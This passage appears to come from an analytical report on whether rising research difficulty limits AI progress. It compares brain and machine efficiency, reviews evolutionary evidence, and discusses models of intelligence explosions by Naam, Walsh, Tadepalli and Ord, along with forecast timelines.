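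Some limits of this kind have disappeared when the design changed. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so doubling a rodent brain's mass adds only about 60% more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small, and doubling the mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human (86 billion), so a biologist who knew only rodents might have concluded that physics rules out human intelligence.

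Food was another limit. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the great apes could not feed more neurons, because they already need to forage for up to eight hours a day to feed the 20 to 40 billion they have. She thinks our ancestors got past this limit by learning to cook, which let them extract more calories from the same food. The human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, compared with about 9% in the other great apes. A data centre is limited instead by the size of its power supply and what its owner is willing to pay.

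### Energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature (310 kelvin), this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics*. At that minimum heat per bit, 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

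If the brain has 200 trillion synapses and each is active every two seconds on average, it has 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. If all 20 watts of the brain's power went to these events, each would use 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 67 million times the energy needed to erase one bit. The comparison is a little unfair to the brain, because part of the energy keeps cells alive and a synaptic event does more than erase one bit.

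The long dispute over Jacob Cannell's forum post *Brain Efficiency*, the source of the two synapse figures above, is mainly about how much more each synaptic event does. Cannell compares each event to multiplying two numbers at a precision of up to 8 bits. Synapses are analogue, and an analogue signal becomes precise by averaging over many particles. He estimates that 8 bits take about 100,000 charged particles and at least 6,000 electronvolts. All the brain's synapses together would then need 0.1 to 1 watt, and its wiring about as much again. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so he concludes that it is probably within a factor of ten or so of the physical limit for its size.

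*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that no law of physics requires analogue signals, and that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs less than 0.32 electronvolts. The table shows how much the choice between analogue and digital signals matters.

| Minimum for one synaptic event | Joules | Brain's use as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 67 million |
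| Digital 8-bit multiplication | 5.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 million |
| Analogue 8-bit multiplication (Cannell's estimate) | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 |

Cannell's estimate for the wiring drew even more criticism. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to pass a bit to the next. The reply points out that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best objections from a contest to check his claims. The physicist Steven Byrnes objected that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at once, so no tile copies a bit from its neighbour. Another entrant calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules that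 Cannell had treated as a lower bound. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose energy with every bit they erase, and he agreed that he should have said so more carefully. This narrower claim is more plausible, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to replace the wiring in a chip or a brain, and almost nobody is working on computers that recover the energy. But it is also much weaker, because a limit on conventional designs doesn't rule out someone inventing a better one.

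Other estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a bit. Laughlin and his colleagues measured the energy blowflies use to process visual information, and *Brain activity and cognition* gives their result as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. These two figures don't match, because 10,000 ATP molecules release only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. But even the lower figure is nearly 300,000 times Landauer's bound. By contrast, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, close to a physical minimum of 2.37 watts. That minimum corresponds to erasing about eight million bits for every synaptic event, because the model treats each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as erasing the one before. Thinking seems unlikely to depend on so much detail, and the paper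 calls its estimate a rough reference.

Two experts interviewed by the foundation Open Philanthropy also differed in emphasis. The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned chemical signals that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert presumed that evolution had highly optimised an organ that uses so much energy (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). Both could be right, since evolution may have made neurons about as energy-efficient as neurons can be, even though they are an inefficient way to handle bits.

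Cannell thinks his conclusion matters for forecasts because, if the brain is near the limit, the first machines to match it will already have most of the possible hardware improvements. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* replied that the first step is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's, so the remaining room for better hardware may matter less. Cannell's post also sets aside software efficiency, which is the subject of the hypothesis of rising difficulty.

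His own figures show that an energy limit would restrict a machine very little. He estimates that a computer as efficient as the brain but a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four electric kettles. That much heat would be fatal in a skull, but a data centre could handle it, and the machine could do as much thinking in a day as a brain does in nearly three years.

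*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that on present-day chips, a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. That conclusion depends on how much computing such a system needs. Carlsmith, in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, given the right software. A machine as efficient as the supercomputer Frontier, the energy paper's example, would need about 12 kilowatts for that, which is 600 times as much as the brain uses but less than a small factory uses. A billion such machines would use several times the world's electricity.

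### Learning from few examples

People learn from far less data than AI systems do, which might suggest that the brain is near a limit on learning. Cannell estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words and that an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion. The second estimate is based on five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Because people sleep and spend time in silence, it is probably ten times too high, so GPT-3 had perhaps a hundred times as many words as a person takes in over a lifetime. People also see and handle the things that words refer to, which makes the comparison less direct.

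The gap is smaller in some other areas. AlphaGo needed the equivalent of about 400,000 games of Go to reach champion level, ten times as many as a professional might play in ten years of training. Cannell's inputs for AlphaZero, 100,000 rounds of training on about 4,000 positions each, come to 400 million positions, or about four million games at his rate of 100 positions per game. He reports only 40,000 games, which would match the professional. Programs also examine many more imagined positions per real move than people can, so they partly replace experience with computing.

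None of this shows how much a perfect learner could learn from the same data. Cannell argues that the number of hypotheses a learner can test grows at most in proportion to its computation, and that brains and neural networks both improve at the rate this implies. He therefore puts both in the best possible class of learners. But such classes ignore constant factors, so a method that needed a thousandth of the data we do would be in the same class. In theory, Hutter's AIXI would need very little data to learn, but no machine can run it, and nobody has shown how close a practical machine could come to it.

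### What evolution could design

Evolution also had to find improvements to the brain, so its record tests whether design difficulty rises steeply. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed as brains got better, and the final steps to human intelligence should have taken the longest.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, finds no sign in the fossil record that the human brain is near an efficiency limit. About 3.2 million years separate Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, from Homo erectus, and only 1.8 million separate Homo erectus from us. Over that time, brain size grew at a steady or somewhat increasing rate. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the difference in intelligence didn't require a brain a hundred times larger.

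One objection is that time is a poor measure of how much natural selection has acted on brains, because selection may have become much stronger once our ancestors competed mainly with their wits. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that it became a thousand times stronger. But if each step needed ten times as much selection as the last, even that increase would cover only three steps.

He also argues that evolution can't keep making improvements whose benefits are tiny. A mutation that increases the number of offspring its carriers have by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance is 0.06% and the time is 87,500 generations, or over two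 million years. Improvements to the brain must therefore have kept bringing substantial advantages.

But the reproductive advantage a mutation gives is different from the intelligence it adds. After language appeared, a little extra intelligence may have become much more useful, because people could learn more from others and gain more by persuading them. Later mutations could then have spread even if each added less intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this point for sexual selection, where being slightly cleverer than one's rivals can bring a disproportionate reward. I think the fossil record makes a steep exponential rise in difficulty unlikely but is easily compatible with a mild one.

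Brain size supports the same conclusion. If an animal already thinks well enough for its needs, a mutation that makes its brain more efficient should lead to a smaller brain, because the same thinking takes less food. Among our ancestors, brains became both more efficient and larger. Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking and extra brain tissue both still brought substantial benefits. The growth in brain size may have stopped, since Neanderthals possibly had larger brains than we do. But the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger heads and the food that larger brains need could explain that without any limit on intelligence.

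Three unrelated groups of animals grew large brains, but their neuron counts don't reveal a common limit. *Brain Efficiency* reports about 20 billion neurons in the human neocortex, the outer layer associated with complex thought, compared with 6 billion in elephants and 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales. The highest count is about six times the lowest. Pilot whales also have nearly twice as many of these neurons as people but have built nothing, so a lot must depend on how the neurons connect, and on having hands and language.

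If the average brain were within a few per cent of the best possible design, it would be hard to explain how people with nearly the same genome could differ so much in what they achieve. Twin and family studies generally attribute a substantial share of the differences in test scores to genes, so small changes to the existing design can produce noticeable gains without much more brain tissue. Brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with IQ, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Yudkowsky cites John von Neumann, who far surpassed most scientists of his time with a brain that was apparently not even twice the average size. Scientific American reports studies in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory.

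It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit just when our ancestors became able to build a civilisation. If they started to build one soon after becoming able to, we should expect to be near the minimum intelligence needed. This argument is suggestive at best, because modern humans lived for a few hundred thousand years before farming, and culture may have needed that time to accumulate.

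Another problem with judging the difficulty from our own history is that any beings able to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence therefore shows that intelligence can evolve, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely that was.

The steps after the human level may also be harder than the ones before it. Much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved comes from language, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations. That gain may be possible only once. Yudkowsky replies that we may be barely past that threshold, since people can't copy skills from one brain to another as machines could. Neither view has much evidence.

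Engineers might keep making progress even if evolution did stall at our level. Yudkowsky argues that difficulty should grow more slowly for engineers than for evolution, because engineers can plan several changes at once and natural selection can't. If one mutation is useful only in the presence of another, it can't start to spread until the other is common. This is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things, although they work very well. Human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, as we would expect from a process that can't start over. Evolution does have one advantage, because it tests every design on millions of animals living whole lives, and developers who need realistic training environments have nothing comparable.

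### The genome as the brain's first program

The genome limits how long the brain's initial program can be. Kurzweil's figure of 23 million bytes is about 184 million bits, or one bit for roughly every 540,000 of the brain's connections. On Edge, he estimated that describing the connections would take a million times as much information as the genome holds, so genes can't list them one by one.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this constraint a genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). He argued that animals rely on inherited wiring rules much more than on learning, since many can walk or hunt soon after birth. If he is right, a child's learning looks more efficient than it is, because the child starts with wiring that evolution has already shaped.

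A starting program of this size is well within what people can write. It is about 70 times as long as Karpathy's nanochat but much shorter than many commercial programs. This counts against the idea that a mind needs a program too long for anyone to build.

A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. Comparing its length with a word processor's leaves out the cell, just as the word processor's length leaves out the computer and its operating system. Engineers who wanted to copy brain development would therefore have to reproduce a great deal of chemistry. But mouse cells work in much the same way as human cells, so whatever makes humans more intelligent than mice must be mostly in the DNA.

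Experience supplies much more information than the genes do. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion glances in a lifetime, at roughly 100,000 bits each after compression, or 10¹⁵ bits in total. That is about five million times the 184 million bits in Kurzweil's estimate, and about as much as Cannell thinks the brain's synapses can store. Most of it must be repetition, since one glance at a room is much like the next. Still, an adult mind is far more complex than its genome, just as a trained network is far more complex than its code. Someone who wrote a program as good as the genome's would still have to train the resulting mind.

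By blind search, a computer made of the entire universe could find programs no longer than about 398 bits. The genome's program is hundreds of thousands of times longer, so evolution must have reached it through a long series of smaller changes, most of them useful or at least harmless when they appeared. The theorems about program length couldn't settle whether improvements to a mind come in pieces that can be tested separately, but the brain's existence shows that they did on at least one path, all the way up to human intelligence.

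### Brains and machines in 2026

The brain is clearly far from an efficiency limit in some tasks. According to Yudkowsky, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov ever did, using 2.8 billion operations a second. Even if Kasparov's chess used only a thousandth of his brain's synaptic events, that was still about 36 times as many operations. Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and bases his case for efficient circuits mainly on vision. People can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only about a dozen consecutive steps. But by 2021 machines had overtaken people even on one standard vision test, putting the right label among their five best guesses for about 99% of the pictures, compared with up to 95% for trained people.

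Machines are also ahead in speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Computer chips are about a million times faster in both respects. By 2026, this speed was useful beyond games, in much broader work such as the port of Bun and the longer software tasks in METR's tests.

The brain still does much more computing per watt than a graphics chip. Cannell estimates that a 2021 chip could match the brain's computing using about 300 watts, 30 times what the brain uses. The chip has less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network, so running one takes about a thousand chips. Those chips could run a thousand copies at once, but each copy would still use far more energy than a brain because the chips use so much energy moving data.

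People also still learn more from each example than AI models do, and they seem to be better at judging which results matter. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the researchers who rejected the AI agents' results had almost certainly read far less about machine learning than the agents' underlying models were trained on.

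## What rising difficulty does to forecasts of machine intelligence

Forecasters have to estimate when machines will match people and how fast they will improve afterwards. Rising difficulty affects the two estimates very differently. While people do most of the research, it probably delays progress by years rather than generations, unless the rise is very steep. Once AI systems do all the research, a small difference in how fast difficulty rises could determine whether progress accelerates or becomes very slow, and published estimates of that rate fall on both sides of the threshold between the two outcomes.

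### The complexity brake

Kurzweil forecast that a technological singularity, in which machines begin to surpass all human abilities, would arrive around 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied that it might happen one day, but only after a very long time. They argued that science runs into a "complexity brake": as researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Their main example was the brain. They wrote that the more closely scientists look at it, the more variation they find in its neurons, and the harder its structure becomes to understand (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

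Slow progress in neuroscience delays AI only if AI depends on neuroscience. Allen and Greaves thought that Kurzweil's dates required "a massive acceleration" in understanding every facet of the brain, but they also considered other routes to AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary of their article, lists three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely to succeed by 2045.

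In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) objected that engineers can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's answer is that even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave, and a working copy of a brain requires that knowledge too.

Developers have since made the most progress by building AI from scratch. Without having to map the brain's neurons, they have built a system that can complete software tasks lasting 16 hours, and language models take very little from neuroscience. Allen and Greaves also saw no exponential improvement in AI research, but METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. The premise that AI needs a detailed understanding of the brain therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2011. It could still be partly right, for instance if machines must copy how the brain learns to match people at learning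 from few examples.

They argue that the brake also applies to AI research itself. This part of their argument has held up better, since the estimates of r in the previous sections imply that each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. But AI Impacts points out that a purely qualitative argument can't show whether slow progress will reach a distant goal by a particular date, so a forecaster also needs rates of progress.

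### Naam's model

In two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross in 2014, Ramez Naam used computational chemistry as evidence that the difficulty of designing minds rises steeply. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, doubling the size quadruples the work. Naam thought designing minds was probably similar.

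His second post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2. Suppose difficulty rises with the square of the level. A level-2 mind then takes 4 units of work, so a level-1 mind must be able to do 4 units per generation, and a mind at any other level can do 4 units times its level. This gives

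next level = √(4 × present level).

The successive levels are 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and they converge on 4. A level-4 mind can do 16 units of work, which is exactly what it takes to build another level-4 mind. If each level is instead e times as hard as the last, the rule becomes

next level = 2 + ln(present level),

and the levels converge on about 3.15. With cubic difficulty they converge on 2.83, lower than with exponential difficulty, because the cube rises eightfold between levels 1 and 2 and the exponential less than threefold.

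Naam was more pessimistic in his first post, where he wrote that if difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Unlike the calculation in his second post, this one assumes that a mind of level 1 can build only another mind of level 1. An AI at level 2 can then do 2 units of work, enough to build a mind of level √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of its own level. But on that assumption the team, at level 1, could never have built the level-2 AI. On the second post's assumption, the same AI would build a mind of level 2.83, a 41% improvement on itself. Branwen objects more simply in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself with almost no effort, producing a successor exactly as intelligent as itself.

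The ceiling in Naam's model depends on the level that a level 1 AI is assumed to be able to build. With quadratic difficulty, the ceiling is 2.25 if it can build level 1.5 and 100 if it can build level 10. The model also assumes that every generation gets the same computing resources. Giving each generation ten times as much computing raises the quadratic ceiling from 4 to 40 and the exponential one from 3.15 to about 6.1. Branwen calls the assumption of fixed computing "glaring", since an AI that lacked the computing for the next step could look for more computers.

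A more basic problem is that every generation in the model starts from nothing. A level-3 mind has to do 9 units of work to build another level-3 mind, even though one already exists. If each generation keeps the work of earlier ones instead, going from level 1 to level 2 takes only 4 − 1 = 3 units. Each generation can then add 3 units times its level to the accumulated total. The table compares the two versions. The columns for kept work are this report's own calculation, not part of Naam's model.

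| Generation | Square law, starting afresh | Square law, keeping earlier work | Exponential, starting afresh | Exponential, keeping earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.41 | 2.99 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 7.06 | 3.13 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 14.0 | 3.15 | 5.14 |
| 100 | 4.00 | about 147 | 3.15 | about 8.1 |

If each generation keeps the work of earlier ones, quadratic difficulty leads to steady growth of about 1.5 levels per generation. Exponential difficulty leads to roughly logarithmic growth, in which ten times as many generations add between two and three levels. Growth has no ceiling in either case. The assumption that work is kept is closer to what real developers do, because they reuse code, data and published findings, although they usually retrain the network itself. Someone who accepts Naam's steep curves should therefore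 expect slow progress, but his model gives no good reason to expect progress to stop.

Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely. The comparison suits Naam's model because its ceiling follows from a guess about what a level-1 mind can build.

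### Shrinking gains with and without a limit

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. He suggested that we might have to program much of the intelligence "painfully ourselves". One of his arguments is that a system could improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If it starts at level 1, gains half a level in the first generation, and then gains half as much in each generation as in the one before, its level is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2.

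Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that the total of shrinking gains does not always have a limit. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows past every number. This is true but helps a forecaster very little. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. At one generation a month, a system that improved this way would need just over a thousand years to reach level 10. For any forecast about this century, it would be nearly as limited as Walsh's.

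Walsh argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns it. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. By 2016, deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and images, but people had made those improvements, and the gains in recognition had not improved deep learning itself. This observation is now out of date, since Ord lists cases in which AI found better methods for training networks, discovered a faster way to multiply matrices, and ran experiments to improve other AI systems. People still choose the goals and judge most of the results, so Walsh's distinction remains useful even though AI now does some of the work of improving AI.

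Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help determine whether machines can reach that level or how much each improvement would add.

### Hard problems and small advantages

Walsh also appeals to computational complexity. Even exponentially faster computers cannot keep up with problems whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and for some problems nobody can find good approximate answers quickly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* restates such arguments, including Naam's, as a series of steps: most important tasks are intractable, so the best possible agent can handle only slightly larger cases than we can; those cases bring only slightly greater rewards; and slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run. The argument fails if any step is false, and Branwen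 disputes all of them.

As with running time, the reply to the first step is that approximate answers to ordinary cases are often easy to find. Branwen adds that people can often change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human at navigating, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo, which had an Elo rating of 3358 in 2016, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882. The difference implies that Komodo would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches (ignoring draws). A company that cuts the last 1 or 2% of waste from its delivery routes may take most of its rivals' business, because profit margins in shipping are only a few per cent.

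Branwen accepts that returns diminish. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion, and it would be hard to show that a cat is eleven times as clever as a mouse. Cleverness has no unit of measurement, which is also a problem for Bowyer's ranking of species. But humans, unlike cats, have changed the planet, so a difference in intelligence that takes many more neurons can still be important.

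This is a strong answer to people who infer from complexity theory that superhuman AI would hardly matter. It is less effective against the hypothesis of rising programming difficulty, because extra resources yield fewer and fewer levels of intelligence. If each level requires ten times the resources of the last, a thousandfold increase in resources yields only three more. An intelligence explosion can continue only if the machines themselves increase the resources available for research fast enough to reach each new level.

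### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Economists' models of AI research make that condition precise. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of computers. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, maintaining the pace of progress takes 1.4 times as much labour, so the doubled workforce reaches the next doubling sooner. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much, so the next doubling takes longer. If r is 1, the extra workers offset the extra difficulty and the pace stays the same.

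*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a forum post about a model of this kind, calls the two outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle". The table compares them on the assumptions that the first doubling takes eight months, researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and efficiency has no upper limit.

| Return to research (r) | Time for the second doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
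|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 months | 341 years | 682 years |
| 0.8 | 9.5 months | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.25 | 7 months | 2.3 months | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 11 days | 2.2 years |

The first row corresponds to Naam's quadratic difficulty when earlier work is kept, since steady growth makes each doubling take twice as long as the last. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the other rows move closer to the row for r = 1, but the dividing line stays at r = 1.

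Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson (2025) put r between 1 and 4 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and nearly all of that range implies acceleration. But they divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, the shortcut that gave a figure three times too high for Stockfish. They also assumed that AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both acceleration and slowdown. At 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long.

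If progress does accelerate, the next question is how far it can go before software is as efficient as it can be. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* covers both speed and size, and the arithmetic behind the table suggests that the two need separate answers. With an r of 2, the first ten doublings take about 26 months and the next ten take less than one more month. Misjudging the efficiency limit by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, would therefore barely change the length of the explosion, but it would change the result a thousandfold. With an r of 0.8, the second ten doublings would take another 93 years, so a distant limit would hardly matter to forecasts for this century.

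### Tadepalli's two conditions

These models measure AI labour by quantity, so they allow enough weak researchers to replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model, from October 2026, divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, an intelligence explosion has two requirements.

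Efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do both have to rise fast enough. Efficiency determines how much AI labour a fixed number of computers can supply. If it rises too slowly, AI that learns to do more kinds of task only divides the same computers among more tasks. If the share of tasks rises too slowly, the computers do a huge amount of work on some tasks while everyone waits for people to finish the rest.

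How much people would slow research depends on how well extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, research output could rise up to about 370-fold. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, output could rise only tenfold, because all the researchers would move to the remaining 10% of tasks and still limit the speed of research.

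Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return, which plays the same role as r, is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92) divided by the yearly growth of research staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. At the central estimate, doubling the total amount of research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed for the next step.

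The estimate for capability uses METR's time horizon as a proxy for the share of tasks AI can do. The horizon's growth, minus the part due to more computing, gives a central return of 3.45. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the same inputs would still give about 1.35. The simulations gave an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Their median was 2.01, lower than the central return because the ranges Tadepalli chose for some inputs extend further on the unfavourable side of their central values.

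In 200,000 simulated combinations of these inputs, the efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of cases and the capability return in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, the only ones that produce an explosion. In another 37%, only the efficiency return was too low for an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

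The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so better data on efficiency would be most useful. Tadepalli estimates that knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

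The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Counting computing for experiments as well as staff lowers the central efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Using the 23% yearly growth of research and engineering staff across the sector raises it to about 4.4, but Tadepalli's simulations don't include growth that slow. Staff growth is also measured since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The model makes an intelligence explosion look easier by leaving out experimental computing as a bottleneck, but harder by leaving out most of the benefit of AI that chooses research directions better than any person.

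### Ord on generation time

The models above treat improvement as continuous, but in practice people or machines have to design, train and test each new system before it can work on the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. In an economist's model with r above 1, efficiency reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that with separate generations this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

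He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI takes over the work of doubling them. After one doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

Capability passes every level within a finite time if the gains add up without limit and infinitely many generations fit into that time. The gains can shrink to 1/n in the nth generation and still be large enough, so Yampolskiy's harmonic series meets the condition on gains. Walsh's halving gains and Naam's original model don't, because both lead to a ceiling. But the version of Naam's model with exponential difficulty and kept work would pass every level within two years if its first generation took a year and each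 later one took half as long as the last.

If generations can't get arbitrarily short, steep difficulty matters again. In the same exponential version, a century of monthly generations would reach only about level 11. Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around its own model, but they would probably soon run out of improvements unless the model also changed. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

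Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases if there is a minimum generation time and each generation improves on the last by the same proportion. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. When they can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. If each generation instead brings a bigger proportional gain than the last, growth can stay faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

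The limits that Ord lists, such as training data and a system's own growing complexity, may take effect at different levels of intelligence. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well below the highest intelligence possible, and different explosions could stop at different levels. Even if rising difficulty did not prevent an explosion, it would then help explain where one stops.

Ord's r is the growth exponent 1 + λ − β, while Tadepalli estimates the ratio λ/β, as do Erdil and colleagues. Both measures equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can differ widely. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. With the Moore's Law figures from Bloom and colleagues (λ of 1 and β of 0.2), the ratio is 5 and the exponent is 1.8.

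Ord also warns against reading too much into an estimate of either quantity. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on returns over the whole future course of development, and data can cover only a short part of it. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but they could fall later, and returns below 1 could rise. Even growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months don't imply that capability will approach infinity at a definite date.

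Someone who forecasts no intelligence explosion can still forecast very fast change. If AI made research ten times faster and difficulty rose exactly as before, the world would make a decade's progress every year.

### What happens to the dates

Forecasts of when superhuman machines will arrive have long varied widely. Walsh quotes Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil predicted the singularity for around 2045, and Walsh's 2016 forecast implies superhuman machines between about 2046 and 2056. Tadepalli notes that some experts now expect AI research to be almost fully automated within a few years.

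Rising difficulty is not by itself a reason to push forecast dates back, because a forecaster who extends the trend in METR's horizon or Epoch's index is already extending progress made while difficulty was rising. The trend held up because companies spent more on staff, computing and data each year. Rising difficulty would delay the forecast if that spending stopped growing fast enough to offset it, or if difficulty started to rise more steeply than before.

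In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency grows in the long run at r times that rate. With an r of 1 and effort growing 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has, ten more doublings of efficiency would take about 8 years. If effort grew by only 23% a year, they would take about 33 years. With an r of 0.5, those times would be about 17 and 67 years. So the growth of research budgets can affect when those doublings arrive more than whether difficulty rises mildly or fairly steeply.

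The time horizon is a convenient example of how a change in the steepness itself affects forecasts. Seven more doublings would take a horizon of 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, or one working year. The table assumes that the next doubling takes 131 days, METR's average since 2023, and varies how long the later ones take.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
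| 10% shorter | 1.9 years |
| The same length | 2.5 years |
| 20% longer | 4.6 years |
| Twice as long | 46 years |

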